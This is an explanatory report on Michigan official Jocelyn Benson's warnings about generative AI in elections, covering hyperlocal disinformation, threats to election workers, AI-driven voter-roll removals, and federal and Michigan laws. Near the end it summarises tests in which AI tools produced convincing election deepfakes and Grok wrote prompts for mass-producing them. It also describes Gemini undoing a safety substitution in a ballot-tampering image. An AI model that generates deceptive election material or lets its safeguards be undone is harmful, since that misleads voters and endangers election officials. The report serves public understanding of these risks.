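# Jocelyn Benson's warnings about AI, elections and the need for federal rules

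## Who Benson is and when the warnings were made

Jocelyn Benson is Michigan's secretary of state and, since November 2026, its governor-elect. In Michigan and most other US states, the secretary of state is the chief election officer, unlike the federal secretary of state, who conducts foreign policy. In 2023 and 2024, Benson warned Congress, local officials and the public that people would use artificial intelligence to mislead voters and intimidate those who run elections. She asked for new federal laws and wanted technology companies to take responsibility for what their products and platforms spread.

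Most of the warnings concern generative AI. Gander Newsroom's *Michigan AG launches site to combat AI election misinformation* (2024), following IBM, describes it as technology that can create original text, images and video. Marc Rotenberg, founder of the research group Center for AI and Digital Policy, described it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Elections in the AI Era* (2023) as "an elaborate statistical technique for inferring outcomes based on large datasets." The software picks up patterns from a very large body of writing, sound or pictures, then uses them to produce new material of the same kind when a user types a request.

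A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Much of what Benson feared does not involve deepfakes. A false text message saying that a polling place has closed, for example, needs only plausible wording and the right address. Misinformation is false information in general, and disinformation is false information that someone spreads in order to deceive. The person who invents the closed polling place is spreading disinformation, while a neighbor who believes the message and forwards it is spreading misinformation. Benson usually mentions the two together, perhaps because either can cause someone to miss the chance to vote.

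### Career

Benson began her career in Alabama, investigating hate groups for the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organization, as she recounts in the op-ed *Worried About Our Democracy?* (2024). She then moved to Michigan and became dean of Wayne State University Law School in Detroit. She has been Michigan's secretary of state since 2019.

Benson became nationally known through the 2020 presidential election. Joe Biden won Michigan, Donald Trump and his allies disputed the result, and Benson defended it. Her office oversaw about 250 audits after the vote, all of which confirmed the outcome. People with guns stood outside her home and shouted through bullhorns that she should face trial for treason. Benson later told senators that false claims about elections lead to threats against the people who run them. She had already experienced this herself, with no AI involved.

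She is also a Democrat who won her office in a partisan election. Benson says the job is not partisan, but not every Republican in her audiences accepted that. At a House hearing in September 2024, Representative Greg Murphy told her that a federal voter registration effort in Michigan operated only in Democratic districts (Committee on House Administration, *American Confidence in Elections*, official transcript, 2024). Benson answered that it was a website open to everybody. The exchange was not about AI, but it gives an idea of the audience she was asking for federal help.

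The Associated Press called the Michigan governor's race for Benson early on November 4, 2026, in *Democrat Jocelyn Benson wins election for governor in Michigan* (2026). She beat Republican John James by nearly 11 percentage points, according to The Mining Journal's *Jocelyn Benson beats John James in Michigan governor's race* (2026), and Democrats also won full control of the state legislature. Her inauguration is on January 1, according to CBS News's *Benson's team launches transition website for Michigan gubernatorial term* (2026).

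### How Michigan runs its elections

Michigan divides the work of an election among an unusually large number of officials. *Testimony of Jocelyn Benson, Michigan Secretary of State* (2024), her written evidence to that House hearing, gives the fullest account of this. More than 1,520 city and township clerks do most of the work, and 83 county clerks have other duties. The secretary of state's department gives the clerks money and training, and its Bureau of Elections works with them to maintain the statewide voter roll.

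Everyone in Michigan votes on paper. Electronic scanners count the ballots, and each county picks its machines from one of three vendors. Clerks then store the paper, so officials could recount the ballots if somebody managed to alter a scanner's program. The state constitution also requires audits. In one type, the risk-limiting audit, officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result. If the sample doesn't support the result strongly enough, they draw more ballots, up to a full hand count if necessary.

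List maintenance is the removal from the voter roll of people who have died, moved or are otherwise ineligible. Every week the Bureau of Elections cancels the registrations of people who appear in federal death records. Removing someone who seems to have left the state takes much longer. The Bureau sends a notice, marks the voter inactive, and cancels the registration only if the person neither replies nor votes by the second even-year November federal election after the notice. Benson reported more than 800,000 cancellations between 2019 and March 2024, about 530,000 for deaths and about 274,000 for changes of residence. The long wait protects people whom the records wrongly show as having moved, which is why Benson, in one of her less publicized warnings, worried about AI systems that would speed up the removals.

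A system like this is hard to attack through its machines, because an intruder would have to get into different equipment in different counties and escape detection in any check of the paper records. Lying to voters is far easier. Smalley's *AI-generated disinformation a top concern for 2024 elections* reports that Benson told the Aspen Cyber Summit in New York in November 2023 that damage to elections comes less from hardware or software than from confusion, chaos and disengagement among citizens. Decentralization offers little protection against that and may even help a liar, since each of those 1,520 jurisdictions has its own polling places and small staff, and a false story about any of them can sound like local knowledge.

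### Why a close state draws interference

Almost every state gives all its electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins there, so both honest and dishonest efforts to sway the election focus on the few states that either side could win. Michigan is one of them. Trump won it by fewer than 11,000 votes in 2016 and lost it by about 154,000 in 2020. In the Council on Foreign Relations webinar, Benson said that in some states a handful of precincts could influence the outcome of the presidential election. Someone might therefore be able to change the result by keeping some voters at home in the right places, without having to persuade people across the country.

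She also argued that foreign governments had a stronger motive to interfere in 2024 than in earlier elections, because the choice of president would affect wars abroad, above all in Ukraine. She named Russia, Iran and China. Her claim about motive is hard to test, but there is better evidence that foreign operations existed. At the House Administration hearing, Representative Joseph Morelle cited the Justice Department's recent indictment of two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and its seizure of more than 30 web domains that it tied to a Russian influence effort. Those cases show Russian interest in American voters generally, and Morelle did not single out Michigan.

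Michigan's clearest precedent is domestic and did not involve AI. In 2020, Benson's office tracked robocalls suggesting that voting by mail could cause trouble for anyone with an outstanding arrest warrant, as Rahal reported in *Benson warns Detroit City Council of 'deceitful tactics,' AI interference* (2023). Benson mentioned the calls while discussing attempts to confuse Detroit voters. Her argument about AI builds on cases like this one. With AI, one person can produce more versions of an old lie, aimed at the same voters as before, and tailor each version more closely to its audience.

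### The statements of 2023 and 2024

On October 26, 2023, about a year before the presidential election, Benson spoke at a webinar for state and local officials held by the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank. Close to 500 officials took part. Benson joined from a car and left before the end. She told council members and county commissioners to warn their constituents before false messages arrived and to give them somewhere to report them. When a city councilperson from Arkansas asked for legal language to copy, Benson offered the text of bills then before Michigan's legislature. Asked how severe penalties would have to be before campaigns stopped treating them as a cost of doing business, she replied, "if anyone has identified that bar, let us know."

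Benson made her most complete case on November 8, 2023, at a meeting on AI and elections. It was one of a series that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was holding on AI with outside experts. Her written statement, *AI Insight Forum* (2023), names five dangers: false claims about particular polling places, deception aimed at voters who speak other languages, harassment of election workers, misuse of AI in removing people from the rolls, and cyberattacks. It pairs most of these with a request to Congress. *Secretary Benson calls for federal, state laws to protect elections* (2023), from Benson's office, said that she "represented the nation's secretaries of state" at the forum, while the statement calls her "a representative of the larger community of state election officials." The statement's wording is safer because the secretaries did not all want the same things from the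 federal government.

Later that month, Benson joined a panel on election security at the Aspen Cyber Summit with Chris Krebs, the former director of CISA, the federal agency that has helped states secure elections. She spoke about "hyper-localized" falsehoods and the violence they might cause at polling places. On November 21 she went before Detroit City Council, mainly to promote early voting, which Michigan voters had added to the state constitution in 2022. AI was her second topic. Rahal reported that she told the council "traditional lies and deceitful tactics" against Detroit voters would reach further with AI, and that she asked its nine members to help educate residents before three statewide elections in 2024.

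Benson's earlier warnings were mostly forecasts, but by the time she testified to the Senate Rules Committee on March 12, 2024, she could cite a real case. Before New Hampshire's primary that January, voters had received calls in a fake Biden voice that discouraged them from voting. Her written evidence, *Testimony of Jocelyn Benson, Michigan Secretary of State* (2024), which has the same title as the later House document, opens its discussion of AI with that call. Much of the rest repeats the November statement almost word for word, including the imagined voter who reads that flooding has moved her polling place. But it omits the passage on AI and the voter rolls, and the section on threats to election workers, though longer and full of named cases from Michigan, no longer mentions AI. It adds a direct plea for the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bipartisan Senate bill to ban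 materially deceptive AI-made content about federal candidates.

The hearing covered election administration as a whole, and Benson also cited AI in arguing for federal funding. Her department's release, *Secretary Benson testifies at U.S. Senate Rules Committee hearing on election administration* (2024), quotes her as saying that AI "underscores the need for federal investment in our elections."

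 because state agencies short of resources could not match its speed and scale alone.

By late summer Benson was addressing the general public. WKAR's *Michigan Secretary of State Jocelyn Benson talks poll worker safety, AI misinformation* (2024), a public radio interview from August 26, followed two "swatting" attacks on her that month, in which a caller reports a fake emergency to send police to the victim's home. The interviewer asked whether she had seen AI used to impersonate candidates or officials. Benson said yes but gave no example, and then talked about foreign interest in Michigan and a recent intelligence warning about Iran. The same month she joined other secretaries of state in a letter to Elon Musk about false election information from the chatbot on his platform, X.

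Others raised AI at the House Administration Committee hearing on September 11, 2024, but neither Benson's written testimony nor her opening statement mentions it. According to the committee's transcript, Morelle mentioned a Republican candidate for Congress in Michigan who had used AI-generated audio of Martin Luther King Jr. as an endorsement. Adrian Fontes, Arizona's secretary of state, described exercises in which his office used deepfakes to train election officials, police and journalists. Benson spent her five minutes on threats, funding and the accuracy of the voter rolls, and the Republican members mostly wanted to talk about noncitizens and voter registration.

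The omission probably means little, since Benson returned to the subject on September 24 in a webinar for Michigan businesses with Ginny Badanes of Microsoft. The webinar was meant to help employers spot AI-made falsehoods and share reliable voting information with their staff. *Navigating AI and Misinformation During the 2024 Elections* (2024), the Detroit Regional Chamber's account of the event, quotes Badanes at length but does not quote Benson, so it is a better guide to Microsoft's view than to hers. Badanes said that AI did not look "super impactful yet" in that year's elections around the world.

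Benson made her case mainly in testimony, interviews and talks to officials, and her op-eds add little to it. The headline and summary of *I'm Michigan's Chief Election Official. Trump's a Threat*, published by the Daily Beast in December 2023, are about Trump and the certification of the 2020 result. In *Worried About Our Democracy?*, published in Maria Shriver's Sunday Paper in February 2024, Benson spends a few sentences on AI, telling readers to be skeptical of images, videos and robocalls and citing the fake Biden call.

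### AI in the campaign for governor

In 2026 Benson also turned to the data centers that supply AI's computing power. She called for regulating them in February, in WCMU's *Sec. of State Jocelyn Benson on data centers, corporate welfare* (2026), and in March gave Metro Times a plan for stricter safeguards. *Benson takes on data center boom with stricter safeguards* (2026) lists her campaign's terms, which included union labor, low energy costs for residents, protection of natural resources and a transparent approval process. Companies that broke the rules would not be able to operate in Michigan. A spokesperson told Bridge Michigan, for *Where Michigan gubernatorial candidates stand on data centers*, that the investment was "a great thing for our people and our economy," but that the state needed rules for it. The issue was politically delicate. BridgeDetroit cited a figure of about 55% of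 Michiganders opposed to having a data center within 25 miles of their home. Benson's position also fitted her campaign's focus on the cost of living, which she named as her first priority in Michigan Public's *Michigan's race for governor* (2026).

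## What Benson said AI would do to voters and election workers

In her November 2023 statement to the Senate forum, Benson called false information the biggest threat to election security and argued that AI would "amplify and expand exponentially" the tactics behind it. People lied to voters and threatened election officials long before generative AI existed. Benson also conceded that AI might in the long term widen access to voting and make elections more secure, but she gave no example of how and did not repeat the point in her March 2024 testimony.

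At the Council on Foreign Relations webinar two weeks before the forum, Benson had said she thought the adversaries of American democracy wanted confusion, chaos and fear. Confusion makes voters disengage, chaos persuades them that democracy isn't working and that they may as well give up on it, and fear makes them expect something bad to happen if they vote. An operation can do all this without changing anyone's opinion of a candidate, so Benson worried less about the more familiar threat of deepfakes of politicians than about foreign adversaries, whom she expected to target voters and the officials who serve them.

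### False reports about a polling place

Benson uses the term "hyperlocal disinformation" for false claims about a particular polling place or precinct. Lists of polling places are public so that voters know where to go, and anyone can copy them. A generative model can turn each entry into a message that names the correct school or church hall, and can vary the wording between messages. In Benson's example, a man gets a text about long lines at his precinct, and a woman sees a social media post claiming that flooding has moved her polling place. He may decide not to vote, and she may drive to the wrong building or stay home.

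Benson thought that details such as the name of the site would make people more likely to believe the message. A person could easily write either one by hand, but writing a thousand of them, each about a different building, used to take time and some local knowledge. AI removes the need for both. When Benson gave senators a spoken version of the example in March 2024, she stressed that she was "not just talking about deepfakes," according to the hearing record, the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's *Administration of Upcoming Elections* (2024). Brian Kruse, the election commissioner of Douglas County, Nebraska, raised a similar worry at the same hearing, that someone would use AI to impersonate him and announce a false change of polling place or deadline.

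Whether such messages could decide an election depends on the margin. Trump won Michigan in 2016 by just under 11,000 votes, or about seven for each of the state's 1,520 local jurisdictions. But a lie that keeps people at home also keeps some of the liar's own supporters at home. In a precinct that splits 80 to 20, every 100 voters who stay away reduce the leading candidate's margin by 60 votes. To wipe out a lead of 11,000, a liar would therefore need to keep about 18,000 people at home, all in precincts that lopsided. Wiping out Biden's 2020 lead of about 154,000 would take about 257,000 people. An automated texting campaign could perhaps fool 18,000 people, though that is a lot, but it is much harder to believe that one could fool 257,000.

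Michigan's voting rules also make the trick harder, because a rumor about a queue on election day cannot stop someone who has already voted. Benson told WKAR that about a million people had voted before the day of the August 2024 primary. The state also had a network for tracing and rebutting false reports of closures or violence. The danger is greatest in a very close race, late on the last day, when officials have little time to correct false reports.

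### Voters who use other languages

Foreign influence operations once needed people who could write credibly in each target language. Benson warned that large language models and multilingual speech models had largely removed that need. An operation can now write one false claim and have software translate it into several languages, without the clumsy phrasing that might once have made readers suspicious.

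She expected many of these messages to escape fact-checkers. She was especially concerned about WhatsApp, a closed messaging service popular in many language-minority communities, where one message could reach hundreds of users at once. The March 2024 testimony repeats the warning about translation but omits the passage on WhatsApp. The omission weakens the testimony, because fact-checkers cannot search private group chats as they can public posts, so outsiders are least likely to notice a lie there.

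Evidence on this danger is thin. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes Factchequeado, a fact-checking network that supplies reliable Spanish-language news to partner outlets, partly to teach Latino voters about deepfakes. Its work shows that people close to these voters took the problem seriously, but it does not show how many false messages the voters received.

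Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* covers a related risk, that chatbots may give voters wrong answers even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Testers put election questions to five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, and judged half of the answers inaccurate. All the questions were in English, so the test did not show whether answers in Spanish or Arabic would be worse. At the March hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar said that ChatGPT had given her an address that did not exist when asked about a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota. Benson's five dangers all involve somebody misusing AI, and she raised the problem of wrong chatbot answers later, in the letter to Musk.

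### Threats against election workers

Benson feared that people would use AI to "flood the zone" with threatening and inflammatory messages about local officials. A single person with a text generator can produce messages that seem to come from hundreds of angry people. The target is often a clerk or volunteer with no security staff. Enough abuse may drive that person to quit, and the same messages may confuse voters or incite someone to violence.

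Benson's argument depends on a link between lies and threats, which she documented in March 2024 with three cases from Michigan. Someone threatened that Joe Rozell, Oakland County's elections director, would be "hanged for treason" over the 2020 election, and police now regularly patrol outside his home. Tina Barton, a former clerk of Rochester Hills, received a voicemail saying she deserved a knife to the throat. A man approached Detroit's clerk, Janice Winfrey, while she was walking in her neighborhood, said he had been waiting for her at work, and told her she would "pay dearly" for her actions in the election.

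These cases are good evidence that false claims about an election can put officials in danger, but they are not evidence about AI, which Benson did not mention in connection with any of them. She also testified that nearly three in four officials who had received threats were threatened by phone, and more than half in person. A text generator is of little use for threatening someone in person, although a false story may motivate the person who does it.

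Swatters targeted Benson in August 2024, and also targeted both candidates for Michigan's open US Senate seat. Benson told WKAR that she expected worse before November, including deepfakes that mimic voices, but she did not say the swatters had used AI.

Surveys give a rough check on whether harassment grew. Klobuchar told the March hearing that nearly one in three election officials reported abuse, harassment or threats in a 2023 survey. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) includes an interview with Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. Norden said the share in the center's regular polls had consistently been around 30%. If AI had "greatly" increased harassment, as Benson said it could, one might expect that share to have risen, but it seems to have stayed at about the same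 high level.

The polls would miss some increases in threats, however, because they count officials, so someone who gets one threat counts the same as someone who gets 500. They also do not show how many of the messages came from AI. Norden thinks that AI contributes to the threats by lending support to conspiracy theories. But much of the damage came before ChatGPT existed. Isaac Cramer, who runs elections in Charleston County, South Carolina, told senators that a group had toured the county's polling places in June 2022, harassing the staff and calling the police on them.

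### Voter rolls

Benson warned about list maintenance software that officials or activists might use to decide who no longer belongs on the voter rolls. She argued that a model trained on past removals could repeat their biases, and named communities of color, college students and people without secure housing among those at risk. For example, students change address often, and if past removals include many of them, a model may learn to treat a student address as a sign that the voter has left and flag students who haven't moved. Outside groups could use the results to challenge thousands of registrations at once.

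Benson did not mention this in her written testimony in March 2024, but another witness at the same hearing said it was already happening. Janai Nelson, president of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organization, said people were using AI to advance "frivolous mass challenges" to voters in Georgia. She named a program, Eagle AI, and said its use was spreading.

Nelson's opening statement contains no count of eligible voters who lost their registration this way. To test the claim of bias, researchers would have to compare the software's mistakes with those of ordinary record matching for each group of voters. Neither Benson nor Nelson offered the committee such a comparison, and the danger remains plausible but unmeasured. Alabama's secretary of state, Wes Allen, asked the senators to shorten the four-year wait before states can remove people who seem to have moved. His request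 did not concern AI, but a shorter wait would leave less time to catch a program's errors.

### Cyberattacks

Benson's warning about cyberattacks partly conflicts with her view that adversaries would target people rather than equipment. She wrote that attackers increasingly used AI to exploit weaknesses in code, improve phishing (messages that trick staff into giving up passwords) and introduce ransomware, which locks an office's computers until somebody pays. Such attacks could completely freeze the system in an unprepared state.

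Benson told senators that foreign governments would not interfere by harming election infrastructure. Senator Deb Fischer, the committee's senior Republican, replied that officials still worried about registration databases, poll books and government websites. Both may be right, since a hacker can attack a computer to mislead a voter. Kruse's biggest fear was that somebody would hack his office's website and change the information or results on it. Such a hack would not harm Nebraska's paper ballots, but it might send voters to the wrong address.

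Before the 2026 midterms, the security company Check Point found about 1,300 new web domains containing "election" and about 2,957 containing "vote" in January, according to PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026). Criminals register such names for phishing, but campaigns and civic groups also register them for ordinary reasons, and the totals do not separate the two.

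The federal support that Benson wanted to strengthen has shrunk. Norden told Hendrix that election officials no longer get the training and free services that CISA used to provide, and that the federal government has stopped supporting information sharing about threats. He said many officials would not take the help back now because they no longer trust the source. He thought states understood the need to fill the gap, and said that almost everywhere except Louisiana now has a paper record of every vote. He described no successful AI attack on an election system. His colleague Tisler, in *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks*, urged legislators to invest in the measures that had worked against earlier threats.

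### The New Hampshire call and the 2024 election

Benson cited only one AI incident in her March testimony, the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire. The state's Republican attorney general was investigating the call when she testified, and the Federal Communications Commission had since banned robocalls with AI-generated voices.

The call supports part of Benson's argument, because its maker used AI to try to keep people from voting, as she had predicted the previous November. But it was not hyperlocal, and it was easy to notice because a president telling people not to vote would make the news. A text about the line at one elementary school is much less likely to reach a reporter or an attorney general.

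Observers who looked for wider effects that year found few. MIT Technology Review (2024) reported in September that Facebook's owner, Meta, had found that generative AI gave Russia-based operations only "incremental" improvements in productivity and output. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called it "striking" how little people had used the tools systematically to disrupt elections. Meta had an interest in reassuring the public, but it could also see activity on its platforms that outsiders could not.

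The Atlantic Council (2024), a foreign policy think tank, similarly found in October that few deepfakes had had the impact observers dreaded and that people mostly treated them as memes. It also reported that Doppelganger, a Russian operation that the Justice Department disrupted in September, had promoted some of its websites with AI-made advertisements. It judged that other operations almost certainly remained undiscovered. Both assessments came before the vote, when a last-minute campaign of false precinct warnings was still possible. In *AI and Elections*, the R Street Institute later concluded that AI's impact in 2024 had been far smaller than people originally feared, but worried that better tools could cause that harm in 2026.

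The record of 2024 therefore counts against the prediction of a flood of persuasive deepfakes, but it is much weaker evidence against Benson's precinct example. Meta's staff and outside researchers study posts, advertisements and networks of accounts, while the voter in her example gets a text message. To learn whether such texts kept people from voting, researchers would need to collect them, establish which ones AI had written, and compare turnout in the targeted precincts with turnout in similar ones. None of these assessments is based on such work.

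### The 2026 midterms

AI became far more visible in 2026, mostly in campaign advertising. By mid-October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, had found more than 220 that used AI-generated material, and most of them did not tell voters so, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, described attack ads featuring defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

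After the election, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads had failed to sway voters. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his US Senate race in Texas, though nobody knows how he would have done without the deepfakes. These were attempts to change opinions of candidates, which Benson had largely set aside in her 2023 statement to concentrate on dangers to the running of elections.

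The Brennan Center's August 2026 brief is more relevant to her subject. Its researchers first posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and put false claims about rigged machines, mass fraud and noncitizen voting to six chatbots. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that all six rejected the claims, even under pressure. This surprised Norden, who had expected the chatbots to give in to persistent users. But half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Claude, for instance, correctly explained why nobody could rig an election by bribing one worker, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

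The results were worse in the tests of images, audio and video. Every tool the researchers tried produced convincing fakes, including a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters and a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box. Most chatbots refused to write 100 prompts for mass-producing such material, but Grok wrote them, which is directly relevant to Benson's point about volume. Some safeguards were easy to undo. The image tool Runway replaced the ballots in a tampering scene with ordinary mail, and Google's Gemini put them back on request. Most of the chatbots also failed to recognize fakes, including their own.

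When the researchers repeated the image tests in October, Ahmed found that ChatGPT had improved and now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. The tests show that an ordinary user could make this material weeks before a national election, but not that anyone used it to keep people from voting.

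Foreign operatives, at least, did use AI to spread falsehoods. OpenAI reported in October that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets. Some legitimate outlets published the work. This supports Benson's warning that hostile governments would use AI to make falsehoods more credible, though the operation targeted editors in many countries rather than Michigan voters on their way to the polls.

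*Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026) forecasts that data AI companies gathered during the 2026 campaign will help aim future ads at "hyper-specific audiences." A campaign could use this targeting to find the few thousand people most likely to care about its message, as could someone who wants to send a false story about a flooded polling place to the people who vote there.

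## What Benson asked of Congress, and the case against it

Benson's main request to Congress was to pass the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which deals with fake audio, images and video of federal candidates. The act would not have outlawed her main example, a text about a flooded polling place, because such a text contains none of these and need not mention a candidate. Some of her other requests come closer to addressing that problem, but most were ideas for senators to consider, with no bill attached.

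### The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act

Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, were among the bill's sponsors. As Benson described it in March 2024, the bill would ban distributing materially deceptive AI-made media about federal candidates in political ads and some issue ads, when the purpose is to influence a federal election or raise money. A candidate who appeared in such a fake could force its removal and sue for damages. Benson reminded the senators that the bill would protect them personally. The Gander reported that it exempts parody and satire.

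StateScoop's *With AI afoot, state election officials ask federal lawmakers for more funding* reported that Benson had urged Congress to pass a different bill, the Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act, but the hearing record does not support this. StateScoop's quotation from her opening statement stops just before she names the Protect Elections bill, and she later told Senator Michael Bennet that passing "Senator Klobuchar's bill against deceptive practices with AI" would be key. The much milder Preparing bill would have the federal Election Assistance Commission write voluntary guidelines for election offices on the uses and risks of AI.

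Benson did not think a federal law would be enough. At the Council on Foreign Relations webinar, she pointed out that it would apply only to federal candidates, which would leave races for governor, the legislature and city council to the states. The Gander reported that she also encouraged senators to lobby their state lawmakers for similar laws.

### The other requests

Interfering with someone's right to vote is already a federal crime in some circumstances. Benson suggested making the use of AI an aggravating factor, or grounds for a longer sentence. That would raise the penalty for people whom prosecutors could already convict, but it would not make anything new illegal. This limit matters in cases like that of Douglass Mackey, who in 2016 posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him in 2023 of conspiring against their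 voting rights, but a federal appeals court threw out the conviction in July 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he agreed with anyone else to do it. A person working alone cannot be guilty of conspiracy, and Benson feared AI partly because it lets one person do the work of many.

She also wanted a federal law against threatening or intimidating election officials in order to interfere with their duties, like the one Michigan passed in 2023. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia was introducing a bill on such threats that week, and Benson supported it. Federal law already covered some threats. The man who left the voicemail for Tina Barton pleaded guilty in 2024 to sending a threat across state lines. But that charge would not cover a man who walks up to a clerk in her own neighborhood, as happened to Janice Winfrey. Benson argued mainly that a law would deter threats, telling Ossoff that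 Michigan's "goes a long way to send a message."

Her requests for stronger protection against doxing (publishing someone's private details so that others can harass them) and for rules on AI in voter roll maintenance were less developed. In November 2023 Benson told senators that disputes over AI in list maintenance "should not be left to the courts" and that Congress should clarify what AI can and cannot do, but she did not propose a rule. Congress could require a person to check each removal, make states test their software for bias, or ban the software altogether, and these options would have very different effects on an election office.

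Benson repeatedly asked for federal money, though she named no figure in her testimony. In her interview with The Gander, she said that federal funds to hire someone in each state "to just handle AI" and to teach voters about deepfakes would solve "a lot of the problems." In September 2024 she told a U.S. House of Representatives committee that states had to scrape together funding from several sources and needed a predictable stream. By then, according to Klobuchar, the Election Assistance Commission had voted unanimously, after the fake Biden call, to let state and local officials spend federal election funds on countering AI-made disinformation. The vote did not provide any additional money. Isaac Cramer of Charleston County complained that South Carolina did not pass such grants on to its counties.

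The funding request may have been her best, though it is less exciting than a ban on deepfakes. An extra employee can answer a false rumor within the hour, whoever wrote it, and nobody has to prove that AI was involved. Her request that CISA warn local officials of threats more aggressively had the same advantage. But CISA has since withdrawn services that election offices used to rely on.

### The ruling on robocalls

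On February 8, 2024, before Benson testified, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on telephone calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use them. The ruling does not cover written messages. Benson welcomed it as a ban and told senators that they could do more.

The commission later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the fake Biden call, $6 million. New Hampshire also brought criminal charges, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025, even though he acknowledged making the call. He said he did it to warn people about AI.

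### Michigan's two laws

Michigan's own rules took effect on February 13, 2024. The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Campaign Finance Act* requires paid political ads to disclose when AI generated their images, audio or video "in whole or substantially." In a video with sound, the disclosure must appear on screen for at least four seconds and also be read aloud. The rule covers federal, state and local races as well as ballot questions. It exempts satire and parody, stations that are paid to broadcast the ads, and websites and newspapers that tell advertisers about the requirement. The same legislation, the Michigan Legislature's *2023 PA 0263* (2023), also requires a disclaimer on recorded phone messages made with AI.

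The fine is up to $250 for a first violation and up to $1,000 for each later one, so a campaign that ran ten different unlabeled ads would owe at most $9,250. Benson had not suggested a figure, but the legislature's fines look low for any campaign that can afford television ads.

The other law makes some deepfakes a crime. Under section 932f of the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Election Law*, prosecutors must prove that someone distributed AI-made media within 90 days before an election, knowing that it falsely represented a person. They must also prove that the distributor meant to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, and to change people's votes by making them believe the person really said or did what the media shows. Both results must be reasonably likely, and the fake must be good enough to fool a reasonable viewer or listener. A first offense carries up to 90 days in jail and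 a $500 fine. A second offense within five years of a conviction is a felony, with up to five years in prison.

Anyone can avoid committing the crime by adding a disclaimer that the media has been altered with technology and that the words or actions in it are not real. In a video, the disclaimer must stay on screen throughout. If the fake is an edited version of real material, the distributor must also say where to find the original.

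Candidates, the attorney general, the person depicted and groups representing voters can ask a court for a permanent injunction against the distributor. They cannot ask for a preliminary injunction, which a judge can issue before hearing the whole case. This protects speakers from a hasty ruling, but a fake that appears the week before an election will probably do its damage before the case ends.

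At the webinar, Benson had described the Michigan proposals as broader than this, saying they would include criminal penalties for using AI to deceive voters about how or when to vote, or whether an election had been canceled. Section 932f applies only when a person is falsely depicted, so it does not cover a fake notice that a polling place has closed. It might not cover even a deepfake of a clerk announcing the closure, because prosecutors would still have to prove an intent to harm a candidate.

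An older Michigan law, which forbids using corrupt means to deter voters, comes closer. Prosecutors applied it to the 2020 robocalls about mail voting and arrest warrants. In *People v. Burkman* (2024), the Michigan Supreme Court held that the law can cover intentionally false speech about voting requirements or procedures. A text that sends someone to the wrong polling place would probably qualify, but a lie about a long line might not. The law does not mention AI, but it can still cover messages made with it.

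### How much should a label cover?

Benson told the webinar that she wanted a disclaimer whenever a communication "involves AI, period, whether it's deceptively used or not." A participant tested this with the example of an ad in which an AI-generated voice read words a candidate had written but never spoken. The Gander describes what appears to be the same case, in which Never Back Down, a group supporting Ron DeSantis, cloned Donald Trump's voice to narrate one of Trump's social media posts. Benson answered that a label makes it unnecessary to argue over whether such an ad is deceptive, because voters learn that the audio is artificial and nobody has to establish what the advertiser intended.

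Klobuchar disagreed about how widely labels should apply. At the March 2024 hearing, she said the committee had learned from a hearing the previous year that labels should not apply to "every single thing when AI is used." *Senate Hearing 118-130*, the record of that earlier hearing, includes statements from Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and from TechFreedom, a group wary of technology regulation. The labeling bill Klobuchar introduced with the Alaska Republican Lisa Murkowski, the AI Transparency in Elections Act, covers ads that are "substantially generated by AI."

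Klobuchar was right about this. Campaigns use AI to clean up background noise, sharpen photographs and translate captions. If a translated caption carries the same warning as an invented speech, voters cannot tell which ad to distrust, and they may soon stop reading the warnings. Honest campaigns would also bear most of the burden, since a foreign operative will not add a label. The word "substantially" excludes the most trivial cases but leaves hard ones. Michigan's legislators did not define it in the disclosure rule, so the maker of a genuine video with a short AI voice-over has to guess whether the video needs a label.

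The disagreement was smaller in practice than it sounded. The Michigan bill that Benson supported ended up with the same threshold as Klobuchar's and covers only paid ads. When the state House passed it, Benson praised its "necessary disclosure requirements" in the Michigan Department of State's *Secretary Benson statement on House passage of legislation to improve election security* (2023).

### The free-speech objection

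Banning deepfakes raises a more serious constitutional problem than requiring labels on them. The First Amendment protects many false statements, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. Critics of deepfake bans argue that politicians should not write rules about how people may depict politicians. A candidate could use such a law to tie up a critic in court during the last weeks of a campaign, and an exemption for satire may not help much if the satirist must hire a lawyer to claim it. Candidates can usually reach a large audience to answer a fake themselves. The critics also question why the law should single out AI, since someone who fools voters with a hired impersonator commits no crime under section 932f, although the lie and the harm may be identical.

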